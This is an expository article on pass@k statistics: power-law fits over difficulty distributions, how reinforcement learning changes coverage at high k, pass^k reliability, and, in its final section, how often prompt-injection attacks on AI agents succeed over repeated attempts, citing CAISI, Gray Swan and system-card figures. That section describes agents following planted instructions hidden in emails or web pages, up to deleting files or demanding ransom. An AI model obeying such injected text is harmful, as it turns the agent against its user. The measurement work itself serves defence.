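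A wide spread in p produces a power law only if it reaches down to zero. If p is uniform between 10% and 100%, the average miss rate is 0.9^n/(n + 1), which after 99 attempts is about three in ten million. If p is uniform between 0 and 10%, the average miss rate is about 10/(n + 1) once n is large. Reaching a given miss rate takes about ten times as many attempts as with the full range from 0 to 1, but the exponent is still 1.

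### The Beta distribution

A Beta distribution allows other exponents. Its density, which describes how common each value of p is, is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α and β are positive. The mean is α/(α + β), and α = β = 1 gives the uniform case. The value of α controls how many very hard problems there are. If α is below 1 the density grows without limit as p approaches 0, and if α is above 1 it shrinks to nothing there.

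Each failure multiplies the density of p among the unsolved problems by 1 − p, which adds 1 to β. So after j failures, the mean of p among the unsolved problems is α/(α + β + j), and the next attempt fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). The average miss rate after n attempts is the product of these probabilities for j from 0 to n − 1.

The power law comes from taking logarithms. For large j, each factor is close to 1 − α/j, whose logarithm is about −α/j. The sum of 1/j up to n grows like ln n, so the logarithm of the product falls like −α ln n, and the product itself falls like n^(−α). With the constant included, the average miss rate is about

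[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

The table compares four sets of problems that all have a mean p of 50%.

| Distribution of p | Share of problems with p below 1% | Unsolved after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 0% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | none (exponential) |
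| Beta, α = β = 2 | 0.03% | 3.8% | 0.06% | 0.0006% | 2 |
| Uniform | 1% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.10% | 1 |
| Beta, α = β = 0.5 | 6.4% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 1.8% | 0.5 |

A model would get the same pass@1 on all four sets, but its pass@100 would range from 94% to almost 100%. In the three sets with varied difficulty, the share of problems still unsolved after 100 attempts is roughly the share with p below 1%. In general, n attempts solve most problems with p well above 1/n and few with p well below it.

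The mean and the spread do not determine the curve for large n. A Beta distribution with the mean and spread that Bay and Yearick measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH has α = 0.29. It predicts a coverage of about 79% after 100 samples and 94% after 10,000, but the actual figures were 82.9% and 98.44%. At 10,000 samples, the predicted miss rate is more than three times the actual rate, because the mean and spread depend mostly on ordinary problems, while the miss rate depends on the few hardest ones.

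### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent depends only on the distribution of p near zero. Their first theorem assumes that, for small p, the density is close to C × p^(b−1) for some positive constants C and b. Then, for large n,

−ln c ≈ C × Γ(b) × n^(−b).

*More Bang for the Buck* gives a short derivation. When n is large, only small values of p contribute to the average miss rate, and for these (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Substituting z = np turns p^(b−1) dp into n^(−b) × z^(b−1) dz. The factor n^(−b) comes out of the integral, leaving the integral of z^(b−1) × e^(−z), which is the definition of Γ(b).

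The second theorem is the converse of the first. If −ln c falls as A × n^(−b) for large n, then the density near zero must be close to [A/Γ(b)] × p^(b−1). This theorem needs the extra assumptions that no group of problems has p exactly equal to 0 and that the density does not oscillate wildly near 0.

The exponent b describes how quickly problems become rarer as they get harder. Under the first theorem's assumption, the share of problems with p below a small threshold x is (C/b) × x^b. Lowering the threshold tenfold cuts this share to a tenth at b = 1 but only halves it at b = 0.3, so problems ten times harder are still fairly common at the lower value.

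Any continuous density that is positive at p = 0 gives an exponent of 1. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted were all between 0.19 and 0.5. According to the theorems, exponents this low mean that the density rises towards p = 0, so very hard problems are more common than if the density were flat there.

*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simple, exactly solvable linear model, where an attempt succeeds if it matches a target to within a fixed tolerance. In the limit of no systematic error, the hardest cases alone determine the exponent.

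### How well the data fit

Schaeffer and colleagues checked whether the measured success rates had the distribution that the theorems require. They fitted a close relative of the Beta distribution, with an added parameter for the largest value of p, because the highest success rate in a set was often only about 1% or 10%. For mathematics, the exponents from these distributions agreed closely with those fitted directly to the average curves. The agreement was less close for attacks, probably because of the stopping rule. They also used the fitted distributions to forecast success at larger n, although *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) and other later work dispute how far such forecasts can go.

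The agreement supports the explanation, but the most important part of the distribution, near p = 0, is also the hardest to observe. Ten thousand attempts cannot distinguish a problem with p = 1 in 50,000 from one with p = 1 in a million, since both will probably show no successes. The fit uses the number of problems with no successes, but its estimate of how small their values of p are depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

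The theorems also describe what happens when c is close to 1, and some of the models were far from that. Even after 10,000 attempts, Pythia-160M's miss rate on MATH was 0.43, still clearly different from −ln c, which was 0.56. A good fit over that range shows the formula is a useful description, but the theorems do not guarantee that fit.

A power law for a fixed set of problems must also end eventually. One of the 128 problems has the smallest p above zero, and once n is well past 1/p for that problem, the average chance of failure falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for values of p spread evenly on a logarithmic scale above a positive minimum. The four-group example is a rough version of this case. Its average success rate rises steadily up to 10,000 attempts, then reaches 99.999% at 100,000.

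Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why difficulty has this kind of distribution. The first is that people who design benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulties. The second is that researchers are more likely to write about a data set if it shows a striking pattern such as a power law. If the first is right, the exponent depends partly on the benchmark. Removing the hardest tenth of the prompts from an attack benchmark could change the exponent a great deal without any change in the model's safeguards.

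### The exception: Llama 3 8B

One model in the attack data, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Its −ln c fell faster than any power law, so its average attack success rate rose much more quickly than those of the other models. On each individual prompt, its miss rate fell exponentially, as it did for the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference by the absence of very hard prompts. Attempts got past this model's safeguards on all 159 prompts within the limit of 10,000 attempts, so there were no prompts with a tiny p to hold the average down. The uniform example in which p starts at 10% behaves the same way. The result supports their explanation, because a theory that predicted a power law for every model would have been wrong about this one.

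*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves under a more general condition that the average miss rate falls faster than any power law. The condition is that the density near zero is at most a constant times e^(−c/p^α), for some positive c and α. This allows very hard problems, but only if they are extremely rare. For example, if the density near zero behaves like e^(−1/p), the average miss rate falls roughly like e^(−2√n), which is slower than an exponential in n but faster than any power of n.

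### Problems with p = 0

No number of attempts will solve a problem with p = 0. Bay and Yearick prove that when a set includes such problems, coverage approaches 1 minus their share. Suppose 10% of a set is impossible and p is uniform from 0 to 1 on the rest. Coverage after n attempts is then 0.9 × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is 81% after nine attempts and 89.1% after 99, and never exceeds 90%. On this set −ln c levels off at 0.105 and stops following a power law, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues' second theorem excludes the case.

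The ceiling depends on how the attempts are made. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* defines it by a zero chance of success under a fixed procedure, and a different prompt or a new tool can change p. For example, the cybersecurity puzzle with the file that failed to download would have become solvable if someone had repaired the test environment.

A ceiling is hard to tell apart from a very slow rise, because a long run of failures does not prove that p is 0. A coverage curve that seems to be levelling off at 90% may have reached its limit, or it may be like the two-group average between 10 and 100 attempts, with a group of hard problems that will be solved only after many more attempts.

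### Levi's earlier derivation

Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived the power law from a Beta distribution a few months before Schaeffer and colleagues did. He started from a model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it, with a different failure probability for each item. He included a ceiling as a separate factor in the formula.

Levi's formula, fitted to coverage curves from Brown and colleagues, had a typical exponent of about 0.35, so halving the average miss rate takes about seven times as many attempts. The other Beta parameter was between 2 and 20, so the mean success rate of a single attempt was between about 2% and 15%. Levi also tested the approach on a small image model that reconstructed pictures of clothing from its training data, counting an attempt as a success if the error was below a threshold. The results agreed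 with the predictions.

Levi showed that a quite different assumption fits the language-model curves about as well. Give every problem the same p, but suppose that the attempts are correlated, so that each one adds less new information than the one before. The n attempts then count as only

1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/n^κ

independent ones, where κ is a constant that sets how quickly their value declines. The shape of an average curve therefore cannot show whether it rises slowly because problems differ or because attempts depend on one another.

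Results for individual problems show that p varies between problems. If every problem had the same p, success rates would differ only by chance, but in Brown and colleagues' data they differ enormously. Bay and Yearick's comparison of five separate sessions also supports this. They estimated that differences between problems produced a correlation of 0.40, while the correlation between attempts at the same problem, beyond what its difficulty explains, was about 0.0007.

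## 2025 to 2026: what a high pass@k says about a model

Reinforcement learning has made language models much better at solving mathematics and programming problems on the first attempt. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that it can also lower pass@k when k is large, so that the original model, given enough attempts, solves more problems than the trained one. Researchers disagree about whether this means the training teaches a model nothing new, and the answer depends on what a high pass@k measures.

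### Better at one attempt, worse at hundreds

In this kind of training, a model makes several attempts at each problem and a verifier marks them. The software then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Yue and colleagues compared trained models with the models they started from. For mathematics, the starting models were base models, which have learned only to predict text. They were mainly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Yue and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, and on programming problems and problems with pictures. The largest k was 128 on some sets and 1,024 on others.

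The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the largest Qwen base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores over the course of training on olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The scores are for other Omni-MATH problems and for MATH500.

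| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The base model overtakes trained models at high k less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models were still 0.2 to 1.2 points ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256.

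Two problems are enough to make the pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version cross. Suppose training raises the success probability on one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on the other from 0.05 to 0.

| Attempts | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

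The trained model almost always solves one problem and never solves the other, so extra attempts hardly help it. The base model is unreliable on both, but a hundred attempts make up for that. The curves would also cross if training had reduced the second probability to 0.1% instead of to zero. The trained model would score 54.8% at k = 100 and catch up after several thousand attempts.

### Where the losses come from

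*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the losses with the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, the slope is 256 when p is close to zero, about 20 at p = 1% and practically zero at p = 12.5%. Training often uses only eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests that p is around 12.5%, so further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256. The training still narrows the range of solutions the model produces, which can eliminate rare successes.

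This argument relies too heavily on a single success in eight attempts. A problem with p = 0.5% has about a 4% chance of at least one success in eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%. But most problems with such a success have little left to gain at k = 256.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved, so a net fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets.

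### Is large-k pass@k the limit of what a model can do?

Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as the boundary of a model's reasoning ability. On this reading, training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, one base model solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two problems, the researchers also checked that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k tested.

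Other results fit this reading. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that on factual questions, the trained models' lead narrows as k approaches 256, and concludes that training mainly makes facts already in the model easier to retrieve. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that training mostly amplifies solutions that already dominate early on.

The boundary that Yue and colleagues describe, however, depends on a sampling setting as well as on the model. They sampled only from the most likely tokens, those making up 95% of the probability at each step, so a solution that needs a token outside that set has p = 0. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a model that gives every text some probability has no boundary.

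### Lucky guesses

A model can also reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1,024 of 64%. Models don't guess this crudely, but a single success in a thousand attempts can still be weak evidence that a model is able to solve the problem.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) offers evidence for this objection. The trained model's lead on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128, which the paper attributes to the small range of possible answers. On LiveCodeBench v6, where a program has to pass tests, the lead was still 5% at k = 128. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that an earlier model in the series kept a lead of about 10% on the same programming problems at every k up to 1,024. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) also reports a lead in competitive programming that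 lasts to k = 256.

Guessing cannot fully explain the crossing, because Yue and colleagues also found it on programming problems, with other trained models. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed easily guessed problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model.

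Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, scored reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and called this score CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought". A smaller language model judged each solution several times. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model caught up with its trained version when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

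On the stricter score, there was little difference between the trained and base models on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. The result also depends on the judge. Accepting some flawed solutions would help the model that produces more of them, while rejecting valid solutions that are untidy or incomplete in style could penalise the base model. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but only on selected problems.

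### Longer training and tool use

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that coverage can shrink early in training and grow later. Early training reinforces solutions that the model already produces often. Once these are nearly certain, their probability can barely rise further, and a better but rare solution can become more likely whenever the model happens to produce it. Yao and colleagues derive this from the rule for updating the model and illustrate it with a toy example.

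ProRL's developers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models for unusually long and reported that they gained new abilities. Wu and colleagues tested both. With 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question on most tests, the second model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Some such changes happen by chance. If a question's chance of success per attempt is p = 1/n both before and after training, it has a 23% chance of counting as lost after n attempts and the same chance of counting as gained. But chance alone would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so it doesn't explain the gap between 48 and 175.

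The totals don't show how results differed between tasks. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single attempts and the starting model on 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, the ProRL model led 28% to 4% at one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% at 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, it stayed ahead at the largest k tested. Longer training can therefore extend coverage on particular tasks, although here it reduced coverage overall.

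Agents that use tools may behave differently, because some tasks require gathering information in several steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person's nationality. Making more attempts with only one search each cannot replace the second search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines pass@(k,T) as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of tool use.

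They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 problems and tested it on 100 questions that needed two linked searches. With five rounds allowed, the starting model scored 36.3% at k = 1 and the trained model 33.5%. At k = 64, the trained model led by 81 questions to 77, the reverse of the usual crossing. It solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved.

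Six changed questions are weak evidence, because if each were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that it was beyond the starting model. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the model would fail all 64 attempts 53% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift in probability among strategies that the starting model already had, which is close to what Yue and colleagues say about mathematics.

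The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mainly raises p on problems that the starting model already solves occasionally. The model also becomes able to solve some new problems and loses the ability to solve others, and in mathematics the losses are often larger. Wen and colleagues note that most such studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because the training is expensive, so the balance could differ for the largest models.

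### Training directly on pass@k

If training for pass@1 reduces coverage, one remedy is to train for pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards the best result in a set of attempts instead of the average, which preserves variety in the answers.

For a single problem, this changes only how strongly training pushes p upwards: it multiplies the push from pass@1 training by the slope k(1 − p)^(k−1). For the base model in the two-problem example, the multiplier at k = 8 is 5.6 for the problem with p = 0.05 and 0.66 for the one with p = 0.3, so the harder problem gets more of the training effort. But if p is so small that no attempt succeeds, the model has no correct solution to learn from, whatever the multiplier.

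*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that training on pass@k keeps a model's outputs varied, while training on pass@1 makes them increasingly uniform. This variety can in turn improve pass@1. Chen, Zheng and colleagues' method estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and skips those that would add little. It raised pass@1 on the OlympiadBench problems from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. A standard method they compared it with reached a pass@1 of 38.2% but lowered pass@256 to 74.6%.

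Another way to avoid the losses is to have a teacher guide the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) does this on problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher supplies new solutions, the result does not show that reinforcement learning alone could have found them.

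### Succeeding every time

For a customer-service agent, one success in eight attempts is a poor result. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with simulated customers, therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. For one task this is p^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so an agent with p = 0.9 succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes.

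Differences between tasks raise pass^k but lower pass@k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks and succeeded in all eight attempts on 25% of the tasks. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, the second figure would be only 0.61^8, or 1.9%. The actual figure is much higher because the agent is very reliable on some tasks.

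The two measures can rank current models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, at 46.9%.

These pass^20 figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers raised each observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts contributes 36%, even though the agent failed once. GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 44 tasks, or 8.7%, but its reported pass^20 is 11.75%. By Jensen's inequality, this plug-in estimate is too high on average, just as the plug-in estimate of pass@k is too low.

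Pass@k and pass^k are equal when an agent either always or never succeeds at each task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found equal pass@3 and pass^3 for GPT-6 Astra on one group of analytical tasks. An agent with equal scores is consistent, but it may still fail many of the tasks every time.

### The case for a Bayesian estimate

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of average accuracy. The method starts with a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about p before seeing any results, and updates it with the data. With a uniform prior, c successes in n attempts give an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). Averaged over questions, these estimates rank models in the same order as ordinary accuracy. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true accuracy with a stated probability, and it can handle partly correct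 answers.

They mainly argue that pass@k rankings are unstable. They compared 11 models on competition mathematics, with up to 80 attempts per question. On the HMMT 2025 set, the accuracy ranking settled after 44 attempts on average, while rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8 took at least 70. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27 and 49.

The intervals are useful because small differences in accuracy take many attempts to detect. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. The method ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 attempts per question, and about 95% of the time after 199.

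However, a ranking counted as "settled" when it matched the order by average accuracy after 80 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to estimate accuracy, but it doesn't show that pass@k measures coverage badly. In the two-problem example, the base model should rank first at k = 100 and second at k = 1, and a method that forced the two rankings to agree would hide that difference.

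The uniform prior is also unsuitable for estimating coverage. It doesn't change how models rank by accuracy, but for a question with no successes in 80 attempts, it implies an expected pass@100 of 55%. An estimate of coverage needs a more realistic prior for very hard questions.

### Matching the measure to the question

With the two models from the crossing example, the answer to "which is better?" depends on how someone will use them.

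| Question | Measure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is a single answer right? | pass@1 | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| How often do ten attempts include a right answer? | pass@10 | 68.7% | 50.0% |
| How often are eight answers all right? | pass^8 | 0.003% | 21.5% |
| What share of problems has p of at least 80%? | Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50.0% |

Pass@1 suits a user who takes the first answer, and a credible interval shows whether a difference in pass@1 is more than noise. Pass@k suits a user who can check every answer, with k set to the number of attempts the user can make. If the reasoning matters as well as the answer, the check has to cover both, as in CoT-Pass@K. Pass^k suits repeated work in which any failure is a serious problem.

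The last measure in the table, Cover@τ, comes from *Beyond Pass@k*. It is the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ, so plotting it for every τ shows both breadth and reliability. Pass@k is a weighted average of this curve, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1), the slope given earlier. All thresholds count equally at k = 1, but at k = 100 the weighted average threshold is about 1%, so pass@100 provides very little information about reliability.

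*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing models' reasoning at values of k between 2 and 32, because larger values reward guessing and make models harder to tell apart. That range would miss many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) instead reports the curve at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, which shows both the gain at one attempt and any loss at hundreds of attempts.

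## 2025 to 2026: attack success reported by number of attempts

Tests of attacks on AI agents used to count a single attempt per case. Since January 2025, some testers have also reported how often an attack works at least once in 10, 25, 100 or 200 attempts. Most of these tests involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

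### Running the same attack 25 times

An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI staff tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings, such as an office and a bank, where an agent working on a legitimate task comes across a planted instruction. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

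For five planted tasks, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the staff ran each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. They concluded that testing with several attempts may give a more realistic estimate of the risk when an attacker can easily retry.

If every case had p = 57%, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded 98.5% of the time. The average miss rate was still 20% after 25 attempts, so some cases must have had p below about 6%, because above that level the chance of 25 straight failures is less than 20%. The average also combined tasks with very different consequences, from sending a harmless email to deleting files and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that a low success rate on a task like stealing data can matter more than a high one on a harmless task.

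Using a better attack raised the success rate more than repeating an attack did. In the office setting, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one, which CAISI developed with the UK AI Security Institute.

### From one attempt to 200

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures in its system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), it reported results on a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security firm that had collected attacks from a public contest and kept those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100, and reports rates as high as 92% for rival models.

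These figures probably come from a chart that also includes attacks by the user, such as attempts to get harmful content out of the model, although The Decoder describes all of the attacks as prompt injections. In its next system card, Anthropic counted only attacks hidden in outside material, corrected the grading, and reported a success rate of 16.5% against Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. The 63% is therefore not comparable with later prompt injection rates.

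The card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026) also has results for an automated attacker called Shade, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. In the computer-use test, where the model operates programs through their windows and buttons, Shade's success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200. Additional safeguards reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. The test probably had 14 scenarios, the number in later cards, so the 200-attempt rates would correspond to 11 scenarios without the additional safeguards and 8 with them. In the coding test, none of the 200 attempts succeeded in any scenario.

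### Claude and its rivals on one test

By mid-2026, Claude models were so close to a perfect score on Gray Swan's first benchmark that Anthropic stopped reporting it. The card for Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a newer benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and at most 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
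| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Sol's rate was about 15 times Opus 5's at one attempt and 10 times at 15. Ratios like this tend to shrink as the number of attempts grows, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

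The comparison does not obviously favor Claude. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The choice of attacks matters more. Models that contestants attacked directly tend to do worse because the attacks suit their weaknesses, so Anthropic warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest.

In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic left out all models that had been targets in the contests. The benchmark had also grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for 1 attempt, 0.7% for 10 and 1.0% for 15. The most resistant rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

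On this version, the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, more than twice the figure in its card two months earlier. The attacks and scenarios had changed, and filters now passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. Comparing rates from different versions of a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model has become safer.

Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rated the model similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic's launch page says the model ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Anthropic found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported a large improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a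 cheaper model, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

### Comparison with the formula

The table compares the measured rates with 1 − (1 − p)^n, using the average single-attempt rate as p.

| Test | Average for one attempt | Attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's first benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
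| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 62.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates the success rate in every row, as expected when scenarios differ in difficulty. For Opus 4.5, it is close at ten attempts but far off at 100. This pattern would appear if each attack attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The rates would then be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100. Many other splits would fit the three reported rates about as well.

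Attack success was uneven across scenarios for Opus 5 in computer use. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had had a 0.54% chance of success, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

The browser results for Opus 5 without safeguards were also concentrated in a few scenarios. Only 3.7% of attempts succeeded overall, but all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, where about 43% of attempts succeeded. Fixing the problem in those 11 would have removed every success the test found.

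### What counts as an attempt

The comparison with the formula is fairer for some tests than for others, because "attempt" has several meanings.

| Test | What one attempt was | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Another run of the same attack | 25 |
| Gray Swan's benchmarks | Probably a different attack from a fixed collection | Up to 100, later 15 |
| Shade, cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | A try by an attacker that refines its attacks | 200 |
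| Shade, coding, cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 | A try by an attacker trained beforehand on older models | 200 |
| Browser test, card for Opus 4.6 | A different attack text | 10 |

CAISI's test comes closest to independent attempts with a fixed p, because only the agent's randomness changes between runs.

For Gray Swan's benchmarks, Anthropic describes the result as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within k attempts, which suggests that each attempt is a draw from the collection of attacks. These attacks differ in strength, and as shown earlier, variety among the attempts at a single target raises the rate. Differences between scenarios must therefore explain why the measured rates are below the formula's predictions.

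If an attacker learns during the test, its average success rate can be much higher than its chance of success on the first attempt. Suppose it fails 100 times, finds a method that works, and uses it successfully for the remaining 100 attempts. Half its attempts succeeded, but it would have had no successes if it had been limited to ten. Successes can therefore cluster within a scenario as well as between scenarios. The 15 successes against Opus 5 in computer use may likewise be repeats of a single discovery.

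The "1 attempt" column in the older Shade results has this weakness. Counting only the first attempt at each of 14 scenarios would give a multiple of about 7.1%, which 17.8% is not, so the figure must average over more attempts. The later cards explicitly report the share of all attempts that succeeded. The true rate for an attacker who gets only one try could be lower.

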